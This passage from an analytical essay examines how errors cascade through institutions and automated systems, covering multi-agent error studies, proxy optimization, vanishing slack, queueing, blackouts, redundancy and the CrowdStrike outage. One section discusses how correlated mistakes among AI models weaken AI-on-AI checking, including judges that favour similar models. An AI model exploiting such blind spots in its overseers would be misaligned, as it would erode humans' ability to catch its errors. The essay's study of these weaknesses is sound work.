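Agents can also find errors by checking one another's work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent working alone with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a program combines their results. In a centralized team, an orchestrating agent divides the task and reviews the results before combining them. In a decentralized team, all the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct links between the other agents. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total budget of text, so a larger team could not do better just by producing more text. The original version covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, and a revised version covered 260 on six.

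The abstract of the original version reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while centralized coordination contained this to 4.4 times. The original text defines these figures as a team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, but that cannot be right. According to the revised version, the single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, so it failed on 53.4%, and even a team that failed every time would have failed only 1.9 times as often. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as the single agent, and centralized teams failed on 53.7%, practically the same rate as the single agent.

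The revised version keeps both numbers but now attributes them to an analysis of the tokens, or pieces of text, in logs of the agents' actions. It describes them as reflecting extra work more than wrong answers. Kim and colleagues estimated a single value for each arrangement and applied it to all six benchmarks. When they tried to predict success from all their measures together, this measure had no significant effect by itself. They concluded that the differences between teams had more to do with efficiency and the overhead of coordination than with the spread of errors.

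The revised version also reports measured errors. Independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, while teams whose agents checked one another made 22.7% fewer on average. The reduction was largest, at 31.4%, on a financial analysis benchmark, where answers are structured numbers that another agent can verify. The effect is modest but useful, and it reflects checking more than the spread of errors. Independent agents do not read one another's work, so they cannot pass errors to each other. Their errors go into the combined result unchecked.

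Kim and colleagues tracked what they call numerical drift, in which small errors in rounding or converting units build up until a result is more than 5% off. At baseline it affected 20.9% to 24.1% of cases. Centralized and decentralized teams reduced it to 18.3%, but hybrid teams raised it to 26.4% as rounding errors passed between agents. Hybrid teams also had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralized teams and 3.2% in decentralized ones. Combining an orchestrator with direct links between agents gave them more chances to check one another but also more ways to go wrong, which fits Perrow's view that extra connections can make a system less safe.

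Checking also took time. A centralized team averaged 27.7 turns to finish a task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. In a tightly coupled system, people may be unwilling to wait for the extra turns.

Teams did worst where the steps had to follow a fixed order, which Perrow lists as a mark of tight coupling. On a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft, each action changes the inventory that the next action depends on. A single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, while the teams succeeded between 17.0% and 34.6%. On the financial benchmark, where agents could look into revenue and costs separately, centralized teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. The shared text budget probably explains part of the teams' failure in Minecraft, because messages between agents used up text that a single agent could use to track the inventory. A company that gave every agent a full text budget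 might see a smaller gap.

### Can the parts predict the whole?

Perrow's system accidents come from interactions that nobody foresaw by examining the parts separately. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well measurements of individual agents can predict the behavior of the whole system. Their model, REPA, estimates how each agent responds to an error and uses these estimates to predict how much of the error will reach the final answer.

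The researchers ran the same question through the same team of AI agents twice, once normally and once with an error added. Another AI model then scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. From many such pairs, the researchers estimated how strongly changes in other agents' messages alter what each agent reads, and how strongly changes in what it reads alter what it writes.

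A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how the prediction works. Suppose a false statement changes the first agent's input by 0.5. This agent passes on 80% of any change, so its output changes by 0.4. A second agent reads that output and passes on half of the change, so its own output changes by 0.2. A third agent reads both messages. Its input takes up 30% of the change in the first message (0.12) and 60% of the change in the second (0.12), for a total of 0.24. If it passes on everything, the final answer also changes by 0.24. Dividing by the original 0.5 gives a susceptibility of 0.48, meaning that about half of the disturbance reached the final answer.

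REPA does this for several kinds of error at once, because one kind can turn into another as it travels. The model unrolls any feedback in a team into a fixed number of rounds, so an error can travel only a limited number of routes and there is no threshold above which it grows forever. Each route's effect is proportional to the size of the error, whereas in the copying model an agent either adopts a claim or does not.

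Yu and colleagues tested the predictions with three Qwen models, six kinds of workflow and ten sets of questions. They compared the predicted ranking of the test conditions, from least to most susceptible, with the measured ranking. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, REPA scored 0.84 on average, while a regression that didn't use measurements of individual agents scored 0.47. Measuring the individual agents greatly improved predictions of which teams were fragile.

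They also used the model to choose which agent should receive extra documents to consult. Compared with teams that received no documents, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more text. The gain therefore includes any benefit the documents would have had regardless of which agent received them.

A high rank correlation is compatible with large errors in individual predictions, and susceptibility measures how much an answer changes, not the probability that it is wrong. The result still counts against a strong reading of Perrow, on which studying a complex system's components cannot show how the system will behave. But the researchers had built these workflows and knew every link in them, whereas Perrow worries most about links that nobody knows exist. The crew of the *Dauntless Colocotronis* could not have measured the route from the cargo tank to the engine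 room because they did not know about it. The method also depends on running the same system with and without an error. A bank could do this with its own software, but a ministry cannot repeat its work under identical conditions.

### What the tests leave out

The agents in these experiments work together on a shared task, and none of them gains from the error. Institutions have their own targets, as the hospitals and insurers did in their dispute over diagnosis codes. Separate targets could make errors spread faster, because the institution best placed to correct a number has a reason to leave it alone if it makes the institution look good. They could also slow the spread, because an institution that expects to be misled discounts the numbers it receives. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

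The agents also have no money at stake. A lender that relies on a bad valuation eventually loses money, which gives it a reason to check the next one. The same loss can cause its own creditors to fail, as in the models of bank failure. An agent that adopts a false notice about a data source loses no money, so it lacks this reason to check and cannot go bankrupt.

The experiments also lack people to check the results or bear the consequences. In Michigan, investigators seem to have caught many of the computer's errors, and claimants knew whether they had lied, which no database recorded. A team of agents has nobody outside it who can complain that the answer is wrong. The agents also often all run on the same underlying model, so they may share the same blind spots.

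Time may be the most important omission for the argument about tight coupling. An experiment lasts a few rounds, and the agents take turns at a pace the researchers set. To test whether faster exchange lets errors spread faster than they can be corrected, researchers would need to keep outside checking at a fixed number of hours and change only how often the agents exchange messages. They would also need to run the experiment long enough for a correction to arrive too late to prevent the harm, as happened in Michigan.

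## Why does slack disappear when institutions optimize?

People can correct a wrong number only if they have time to look at it, and that time is a form of slack. An institution pays for it every day, while the failure it guards against may come once in ten years or never, so managers have an obvious reason to trim it. A theorem about incomplete goals helps explain why they would go on until almost none is left, and a formula about queues explains why the harm can come suddenly after years in which the trimming seemed safe.

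### What a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that works for a person who can tell it only part of what she wants. She values *L* attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. She gives the machine a proxy that counts only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and the machine changes the world step by step to raise the proxy.

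Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out has fallen to its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the process would not yet have settled.

The theorem requires that giving up a little of any attribute frees resources for the others, and that the proxy always rises when a counted attribute rises, so no score is high enough for the machine to stop optimizing. Slack seems to meet the first condition well. Cutting an appeals office's spare hours frees staff time for casework, and a target for cases closed per employee does not count those hours. The second condition fits less well, because many managers stop pushing once they have met a target.

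Suppose an office's total value is the sum of its output and its slack, and the squares of the two cannot add up to more than 100. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a limit of this form in their illustration.) A manager now raises output step by step.

| Output (counted) | Slack (not counted) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

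The early steps help the office because it had more slack than it needed. Total value peaks at about 14.1, when output and slack are equal, and then falls, but a manager who looks only at output sees improvement at every step in the table. The last step is the worst trade-off, giving up 2.8 units of slack for 0.4 units of output.

Having no slack is not necessarily a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their first result may not even be harmful. Their second theorem covers harm, and it applies when, for any level of value *u*, the achievable states worth at least *u* form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If so, and if some omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimizing a fixed proxy eventually leaves the person with no more than *u*, whichever attributes the proxy counts. This tends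 to happen when each further unit of an attribute is worth less, or takes more resources to produce, than the one before. Spare hours cannot fall below zero, so the theorem alone does not guarantee that an office without them will fail badly.

Some slack affects the metric being optimized. A shop that runs out of stock loses sales, so a manager who maximizes sales will keep some stock. Under the theorem, slack is at risk when its benefit arrives after the manager's results are measured or goes to somebody else. This is often true of time spent checking. For example, a bank that catches a false valuation before it sells the loan mostly protects the buyer.

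Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to make the machine hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is the formal equivalent of a reserve that nobody may touch, though they admit that a large and unknown set of attributes is hard to protect. The second is for the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. In their model, this guarantees improvement if each new proxy includes what matters most at that moment, the machine wastes nothing, and it does not change the world too quickly for the person to react. That last requirement is close to Perrow's point about tight coupling.

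### Quiet years and the accepted margin

The manager in the table could in principle look up how much slack was left, but people running a real operation seldom know how close they are to an accident. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen built a model around this uncertainty in 1997, and *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), written with the anaesthetist Richard Cook, applies it to hospitals. In the model, an organization's current position, called its operating point, lies between three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and accident. Pressure to save money pushes the operating point away from economic failure, and pressure to save effort pushes it away from overwork. Both push it toward the accident boundary, though nobody intends this.

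Organizations keep an accepted margin, a line that staff are not supposed to cross, set some way short of the accident boundary. But nobody knows exactly where that boundary is, because only an accident shows it clearly. When an operation crosses the margin and nothing goes wrong, people may reasonably conclude that the margin was too cautious. After enough such episodes, they routinely work beyond the old margin. A painful and well-publicized accident moves the margin back in one step, and then the drift can begin again.

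In one of Cook and Rasmussen's examples, a surgical team had to cancel an operation after anaesthetizing the patient. The patient would have needed an intensive care bed afterwards, and the team had been counting on one that another patient was due to leave. The other patient's condition got worse, so the bed stayed occupied. Starting surgery before a bed was free had become routine there, and presumably a bed had usually come free in time.

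Improvements in safety may not last. Cook and Rasmussen quote Hirschhorn's "law of stretched systems", which holds that "every system always operates at its capacity" and that people soon stretch any improvement. They argue that information technology may move the accident boundary further away, but that the accepted margin can move with it, and that the technology also couples the parts of a hospital more tightly. By the same logic, a bank that buys software to catch false valuations might then employ fewer surveyors and end up as exposed as before.

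*Developing a System Resilience Approach to the Improvement of Patient Safety* (Williams, 2011) adds a fourth boundary to the model, for missing government targets. A target is a proxy, so this boundary brings in Goodhart's law. A hospital under pressure to avoid missing a waiting-time target can move closer to an accident while its published results improve. Williams studied two National Health Service hospitals in England in consecutive winters, when demand for beds was high, and found that staff grew used to falling standards of care.

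Rasmussen's model can explain drift after the fact, but it is hard to test. It provides no way to measure the distance to the accident boundary, and Cook and Rasmussen acknowledge that researchers had done little to locate the operating point of any real system. An investigator who knows that an accident happened can nearly always find a margin that had moved. Testing the model would require measuring margins in many organizations and checking whether those that drifted had more accidents.

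### One patient waiting for a lift home

Cook and Rasmussen's main case comes from a large urban American hospital. Near the end of a routine operation, a nurse called the recovery room to say that patient A would soon arrive, but the recovery room was full. Patient B was there but should have gone straight to intensive care, which was also full. One intensive care bed held patient C, who was well enough for an ordinary ward. The ward had no bed for C because patient D, who was ready to go home, was still waiting for a relative to collect him. Patient A had to stay in the operating room until a recovery bed was free.

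A patient's late lift home would not normally matter to a surgeon. Hospital units can usually buffer one another because each has its own staff and some freedom to improvise. When intensive care is full, for example, the recovery room or the emergency department can look after a patient for a while. But this hospital had been full for several weeks, so no unit could absorb a delay in another. The hospital had moved from loose to tight coupling without being redesigned. Cook and Rasmussen call this "going solid", the nuclear operators' term for the condition that the Three Mile Island crew had learned to avoid in the pressurizer.

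The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators paired each patient coming out of surgery with one they expected to discharge, and senior managers helped make minute-by-minute decisions about beds. In effect they replaced spare beds with planning, which depends much more on accurate information. A full hospital also spreads its fixed costs over more patients, so anyone judging this one by its finances might have seen an improvement.

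Cook and Rasmussen observe that a full hospital gives its staff reasons to make information about beds and patients less accurate. A unit can delay a new admission by claiming that an empty bed is "being cleaned". A doctor can keep a patient who is ready to leave in an intensive care bed until another of the doctor's patients needs it. Nurses can overstate how sick their patients are so that the hospital sends more staff. These tactics create private slack, which makes sense for the unit and may well protect its patients, but they make the rest of the hospital fuller.

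They also create proxy errors. The hospital's count of free beds and its measure of how sick patients are both become less accurate just when managers have started to depend on them. The case matters for cascading metric failures because it links the loss of slack to wrong numbers.

### Why the harm is sudden

Suppose that one person reviews appeals against an automated system's decisions. An appeal takes her half an hour on average, so she could finish 16 in an eight-hour day. If about 11 arrive each day, she is busy 70% of the time. Appeals still have to wait, because they arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. The mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the average wait in 1961:

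average wait ≈ *u*/(1 − *u*) × (*a*² + *v*²)/2 × *T*

Here *T* is the average time one case takes, and *u* is the share of the reviewer's time in use. The ratio *a* measures how irregularly cases arrive. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by the average gap, and *v* is the same ratio for the lengths of cases. With ordinary variability both are about 1, so the middle factor is about 1 and the wait, as a multiple of *T*, depends only on *u*. That multiple is about 2.3 at 70% use, 5.7 at 85% and 19 at 95%.

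| Share of time in use | Cases finished per day | Average wait (working hours) | Working days to clear a backlog of 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11.2 | 1.2 | 21 |
| 85% | 13.6 | 2.8 | 42 |
| 95% | 15.2 | 9.5 | 125 |

The wait grows so abruptly because the formula divides by 1 − *u*, which is the reviewer's slack. When little slack is left, halving it roughly doubles the wait. A manager who fills the reviewer's day from 70% to 85% gets 2.4 more cases finished and adds about an hour and a half to the wait, which few of the people waiting may notice. Going from 85% to 95% gains only 1.6 cases and adds more than six and a half hours, so a manager who relied on experience of the first change would underestimate the delay from the second.

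The last column concerns recovery. A reviewer can work through a backlog only in her spare time, since new cases keep arriving. If new cases fill 70% of her time, she can handle 4.8 extra cases a day. If they fill 95%, she can handle 0.8. If a software fault produces 100 wrong decisions in one morning and everyone affected appeals, the reviewer at 95% needs about six months to catch up.

When a reviewer has less spare time, the correction rate in the copying formula also falls. In the earlier example, five institutions passed reports between them ten times a day. If those exchanges are spread over eight working hours, an error goes through about two of them before a reviewer who is busy 70% of the time deals with it, and about twelve if she is busy 95% of the time. She may be just as careful in both cases, though hurry could make her less so. Michigan cut its fraud investigators just as MiDAS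 began producing findings for people to dispute.

Irregular arrivals make waits longer. Automated systems are likely to produce errors in clusters, because one fault affects every case of the same kind. If *a* is 3 instead of 1, the middle factor is 5, and even the desk at 70% use has an average wait of nearly six hours. Kingman's formula assumes that the gaps between arrivals are independent. A shared fault violates that assumption, so actual waits could be longer than the formula predicts.

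The formula covers a single reviewer, however, and large teams cope much better. With ten reviewers taking cases from one queue, the calculated average wait is 11 minutes at 85% use, 50 minutes at 95% and almost five hours at 99%. Waits still rise suddenly, but at a higher level of use. *Associations between in-hospital bed occupancy and unplanned 72-h revisits*, a study of return visits to the emergency department, notes the same effect in hospitals, where pooling resources seems to let larger systems run at higher average occupancy.

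Hospital bed shortages, like the reviewer's queue, rise steeply once there is little spare capacity. In *Dynamics of bed use in accommodating emergency admissions*, Bagust, Place and Posnett (1999) simulated a hypothetical English hospital to find how often an emergency patient would need a bed when none was free. *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers*, a paper on planning hospital capacity, reports that they modelled a pool of 200 medical beds. Immediate access to a bed began to fail when average occupancy was between 80% and 85%, and bed crises appeared at around 90%. The same paper compares this with a queue formula for 200 beds, in which the share of patients who find no bed rises from about 0.1% at 83% occupancy to 1% at 90% and 3% at 93%.

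The paper also warns that planners commonly misuse this result by treating 85% as a safe level of occupancy for whole hospitals, when it applies only to a pool of 200 beds. It also notes that Bagust and colleagues set the difference between summer and winter admissions artificially low, so a real pool of that size might get into trouble at a lower average yearly occupancy. No single percentage is safe for every review desk either, because a small team of specialists needs a larger share of spare time than a big general team. The small team would therefore look less efficient on any measure of cases per person.

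### When only failures restore slack

Slack can grow back, but often only after something has gone wrong. In *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) explore the consequences using OPA, a simulation of an electricity grid.

1. Demand grows a little everywhere. In the real American grid it had been growing by about 2% a year.
2. Lines may fail at random. The power they carried moves to other lines, and any line that this overloads may fail too, which moves the power again. If the grid can no longer supply everybody, there is a blackout.
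3. After a blackout, engineers add capacity to the lines that were involved. They leave the other lines alone.

Growing demand uses up a power grid's slack, and blackouts prompt engineers to add more. When the grid has plenty of slack, blackouts and upgrades are rare, so demand catches up with capacity. When it has too little, blackouts become frequent and upgrades outpace demand. In the simulation, the load on the average line settled at about 70% of its capacity. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics* (Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues, 2020) uses a later version of the model, which gives a failed line 7% more capacity. Demand growth of 2% a year would use up that increase in about three and a half years.

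The balance lies close to what Dobson and colleagues call a critical point, a level of loading beyond which the average blackout suddenly becomes much larger. Near this point, blackout sizes follow a power law, in which large blackouts are rarer than small ones but far more common than they would be if lines failed independently. Records from North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China show roughly this pattern, which is consistent with real grids operating near a critical point but does not prove that they do. Dobson and colleagues call it an open question how close real grids are to this balance.

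Dobson and colleagues also tested the effect of preventing small blackouts. In one test, overloaded lines did not fail as long as fewer than ten were overloaded, as if operators had become better at handling minor trouble. Small failures became rarer, but they had also been prompting upgrades. Once the grid had adjusted to having fewer of them, large failures were more common than before. Dobson and colleagues compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up for a bigger one.

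This effect depends on the method. Carreras and colleagues added sudden bursts of demand to the model, then let smart appliances postpone them when total demand was high and catch up when it was low. For moderate bursts, this kept blackouts about as infrequent as they had been without bursts, and the largest blackouts did not become more common. The results may differ because postponing demand reduces the strain on the grid at its busiest hours, whereas the earlier test only stopped the strain from causing failures.

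Institutions that exchange numbers may follow a similar pattern, though nobody seems to have modelled it. If a benefits agency hires reviewers only after a scandal, it will tend to have just enough to avoid frequent scandals. If software then fixes the small, visible errors, the agency stops getting the complaints that justified employing the reviewers, and it may have too few reviewers when a less familiar error occurs.

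### People as slack that nobody planned

Institutions' dependence on people has also given them a form of slack that nobody planned or budgeted for. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly through deliberate control, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because they cannot function without people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and skilled workers has reasons to educate them and keep their cooperation. Its officials also use judgement when applying rules and can refuse orders. If AI systems replace people in these roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to human needs, even if every system does what its owner asked.

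The main historical analogy is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Such states tend to be less answerable to the public. The analogy has limits, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Perhaps accountability survives if it is well established before a state stops depending on its citizens, in which case the order of events would matter for AI too.

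The same argument applies to wrong numbers. A clerk who processes benefit claims may notice that a claimant's record makes no sense, and ring an employer to ask. The agency got that check without budgeting for it, because it could not close a case without a clerk. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a target for closed cases indirectly counted the clerk's judgement. Once software can close cases alone, that judgement becomes an omitted attribute, and the agency has to pay for it separately. However, having people involved does not guarantee a check, since Michigan's investigators let many of the computer's errors through.

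Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this slack hard to keep, because firms that insist on strict human oversight would be slower and more expensive than rivals that don't, and might go out of business. Failures may eventually cost careless firms more than they saved, but this may happen too late to help the careful ones. Suppose that checking costs 2% of a firm's revenue every year, and prevents a failure that would cost 30% of a year's revenue and has a 10% chance of happening in any year. Checking is worth it on average, since it prevents an expected loss of 3% a year. But a rival that does no checking has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a failure. During those years it can charge less, and its managers can present their results as proof that checking is a waste. Careful firms are more likely to win in the end when failures are frequent, or when customers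 and lenders can see which firms check.

Kulveit and colleagues support their case with reasoning and historical comparisons, and do not measure how much responsiveness any institution has lost through automation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. This criticism applies less to the point about clerks, because the software that replaced Michigan's investigators followed fixed rules. But the larger claim, that people could permanently lose influence over governments and economies, depends on AI becoming able to do nearly everything that institutions now need people for.

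### Slack that survives

Slack can survive optimization when the law requires it. Airliners must carry more fuel than the trip should need, banks must hold capital against losses, and office buildings must have fire exits that go unused for decades. This is consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because a legal requirement raises the minimum to which an omitted attribute can fall. Based on the theorem, we would expect firms to hold little more than the law requires.

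In Carreras and colleagues' simulated power grid, companies add generating capacity whenever the margin above demand falls to 20%, without waiting for a blackout, so that reserve never runs out. The lines have no such rule and drift toward the critical point, and spare generating capacity is of little use to customers if the lines cannot deliver the power. Even with the reserve, the simulated grid had about 0.3 blackouts a day before the researchers added any bursts of demand, though the model counts the loss of as little as a hundred-thousandth of the supply as a blackout.

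Insurers can preserve slack through prices. If removing the sprinklers raises a factory owner's premium, her proxy now accounts for them, because she is already trying to reduce that cost. This works best for losses such as fires, where insurers have many past claims to learn from. It would work less well for a cascade among automated institutions, since nobody has yet documented a full-scale one. Insurers also compete for customers and might relax their conditions after some quiet years, which would fit Rasmussen's model.

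Cook and Rasmussen describe organizations that keep a fairly fixed margin, such as those in US commercial aviation and nuclear power. People in these organizations share an accurate idea of where the operating point is. Regulators usually watch them closely, which suggests that outside pressure can maintain a margin for a long time. But it is hard to know how much the regulators contribute, because they tend to watch the industries whose accidents frighten people most, and those industries have strong reasons of their own to be careful.

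These cases narrow the claim. Slack is at risk when no rule requires it, no price reflects its value, and its benefits come late or go to someone else. Time spent checking numbers for the benefit of other institutions often meets all of these conditions.

Legal requirements to keep slack can also fail. If a hospital must keep one intensive care bed empty at all times, it can never put a patient in it, so the bed is not a buffer. Regulators also have to measure a reserve to enforce a requirement, and the measured reserve is a proxy for the real one. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 million and debts of $96 million, and the law requires a buffer of 4%. Half of the assets are warehouses, which an automated valuation service has overstated by $5 million. The bank's assets are really worth $95 million, less than it owes. On paper it still meets the requirement, so neither the bank nor its regulator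 has a reason to act until somebody tries to sell a warehouse.

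## When do redundancy and independent checks fail?

Spare time for checking is useful only if the checks find the errors. Institutions often rely on redundancy to find them, meaning a second way of doing or checking the same thing. But a second check helps only to the extent that it is independent of the first.

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *q* of all errors. Let *c* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if a miss by one tells you nothing about the other, and 1 if they always miss the same errors. Then

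chance that both miss an error = *q*² + *c* × *q*(1 − *q*).

Suppose two checkers each miss an error with probability *q*. If they are independent, the chance that both miss it is *q*². That chance can never exceed *q*, so a shared weakness can add at most *q* − *q*², or *q*(1 − *q*). The correlation *c* is the fraction of this maximum that the weakness adds. This table assumes that each checker misses 10% of errors.

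| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A less accurate second checker can be the better choice if its misses are independent of the first checker's. If the first checker misses 10% of errors, adding a second that independently misses 30% leaves 3% undetected, while adding one that misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's, leaves 6.4%.

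### How alike are AI models' mistakes?

An institution that uses one AI model to check another may not get an independent check, even if the models come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

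Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and size. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between them. A bank that used one to check the other would have had almost no second check, and it could not have known this from the names.

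In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much two AI models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge marked 71% of answers from a small model in its own family as right, compared with 67% for a larger model from another developer. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51%. The link between similarity and marks remained after they controlled for accuracy.

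Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests.

Work from 2026 mostly points the same way. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

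effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*),

where *k* is the number of judges. For nine judges this gives about 2.2, and no number of judges with the same correlation could give more than 1/*c*, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas Kohli calculated that nine independent judges would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence predicts fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

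Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

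However, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that when three leading models checked the work of AI agents, their mistakes overlapped by only 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for coding. These figures are not correlations. If overlap means the number of errors both models made divided by the number that at least one made, then for two checkers that each miss 10%, an overlap of 16.1% corresponds to a *c* of about 0.2. That is well below 0.6, but the second checker would still let through nearly three times as many of the errors the first one missed as an independent checker would.

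### Why pairs of checkers can mislead

With three or more checkers, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail. If three checkers each miss 100 of 1,000 errors, and any two of them have 40 misses in common, the correlation between each pair is 0.33. All three miss 40 errors if every pair shares the same 40, but none if each pair shares a different 40.

Chen (2026) proves this in general in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and measures how much it matters. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. A vote, or any other method that chooses one of the models' answers, could therefore have been right at most 94.8% of the time. The count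 is small, so the true rate of shared failure could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a problem with a faulty answer key would also be counted as one that every model failed.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Institutions may end up with similar checkers even when each chooses sensibly. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied firms that hire from the same applicants and rank them with the same algorithm. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than independent, noisier judgements would.

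In a simplified example, two firms want to hire the one outstanding applicant in a pool, and each is equally likely to choose first. A human recruiter recognizes her 50% of the time, and an algorithm does so 70% of the time. If each firm uses its own recruiter and the two judge independently, the chance that one of them hires her is 75%, so each firm has a 37.5% chance. A firm that switches to the algorithm raises its own chance to 52.5% and cuts the other's to 32.5%. The other firm then does better by switching too, but this leaves each with a 35% chance, lower than when both used the less accurate human recruiters. Nobody hires her 30% of the time, up from 25%, because both firms now overlook her whenever the algorithm does.

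Kim and colleagues simulated a similar market with real résumés. Each of 20 firms chose a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas 0.3% would have got none if the firms' preferences had been independent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% is not an error rate.

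Researchers disagree about whether monoculture is bad overall. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan (Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 paper) argue that it is less of a problem than critics have supposed, and they doubt that it makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. These arguments are mostly about hiring, where somebody else usually gets the job that a wrongly rejected applicant loses. When a false valuation passes five banks' checks, there is no such offsetting gain, so the defence of monoculture carries over only weakly to checking.

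### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside the Windows operating system to watch for attacks. Computers that received it crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that this happened to 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. A spare server didn't help if it also ran Falcon on Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, one at a time, which took days.

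CrowdStrike's own safeguards also failed together. According to the root-cause analysis the company published that August, the definition behind the update listed 21 inputs, while the program supplied only 20. The automated validator that checked the update before release also expected 21, so it passed the update. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the last input, so testing had not exposed the mismatch. Customers could keep some computers one or two versions behind, but that setting covered only the main program, and updates of this kind went to every machine.

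This was a common-mode failure and not a cascade, since no institution misled another, but it shows how several layers of protection can amount to only one. An organization could have counted the spare servers, the validator and the staggered versions as separate safeguards until that morning.

### Three ways that redundancy can backfire

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues, for three reasons, that adding backups can make a system less safe. He was writing about plans to put more guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his main examples.

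Redundancy can fail when an extra part itself causes a shared failure. Sagan's example is an aircraft in which 40% of engine failures, such as those that start a fire, destroy the other engines too. If each engine has a 1% chance of failing on a flight, the chance of losing all power is 1% with one engine, about 0.8% with two, and about 1.2% with three. With two or three engines, nearly all the danger comes from one engine failing and destroying the others, and a third engine adds another way for this to happen. Farnam Street quotes Sagan as saying that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

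Redundancy can also fail because people who know about a backup may rely on it, which Sagan calls social shirking. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers made each one less careful, but they could also have missed the fault for a shared reason, such as working from the same drawings.

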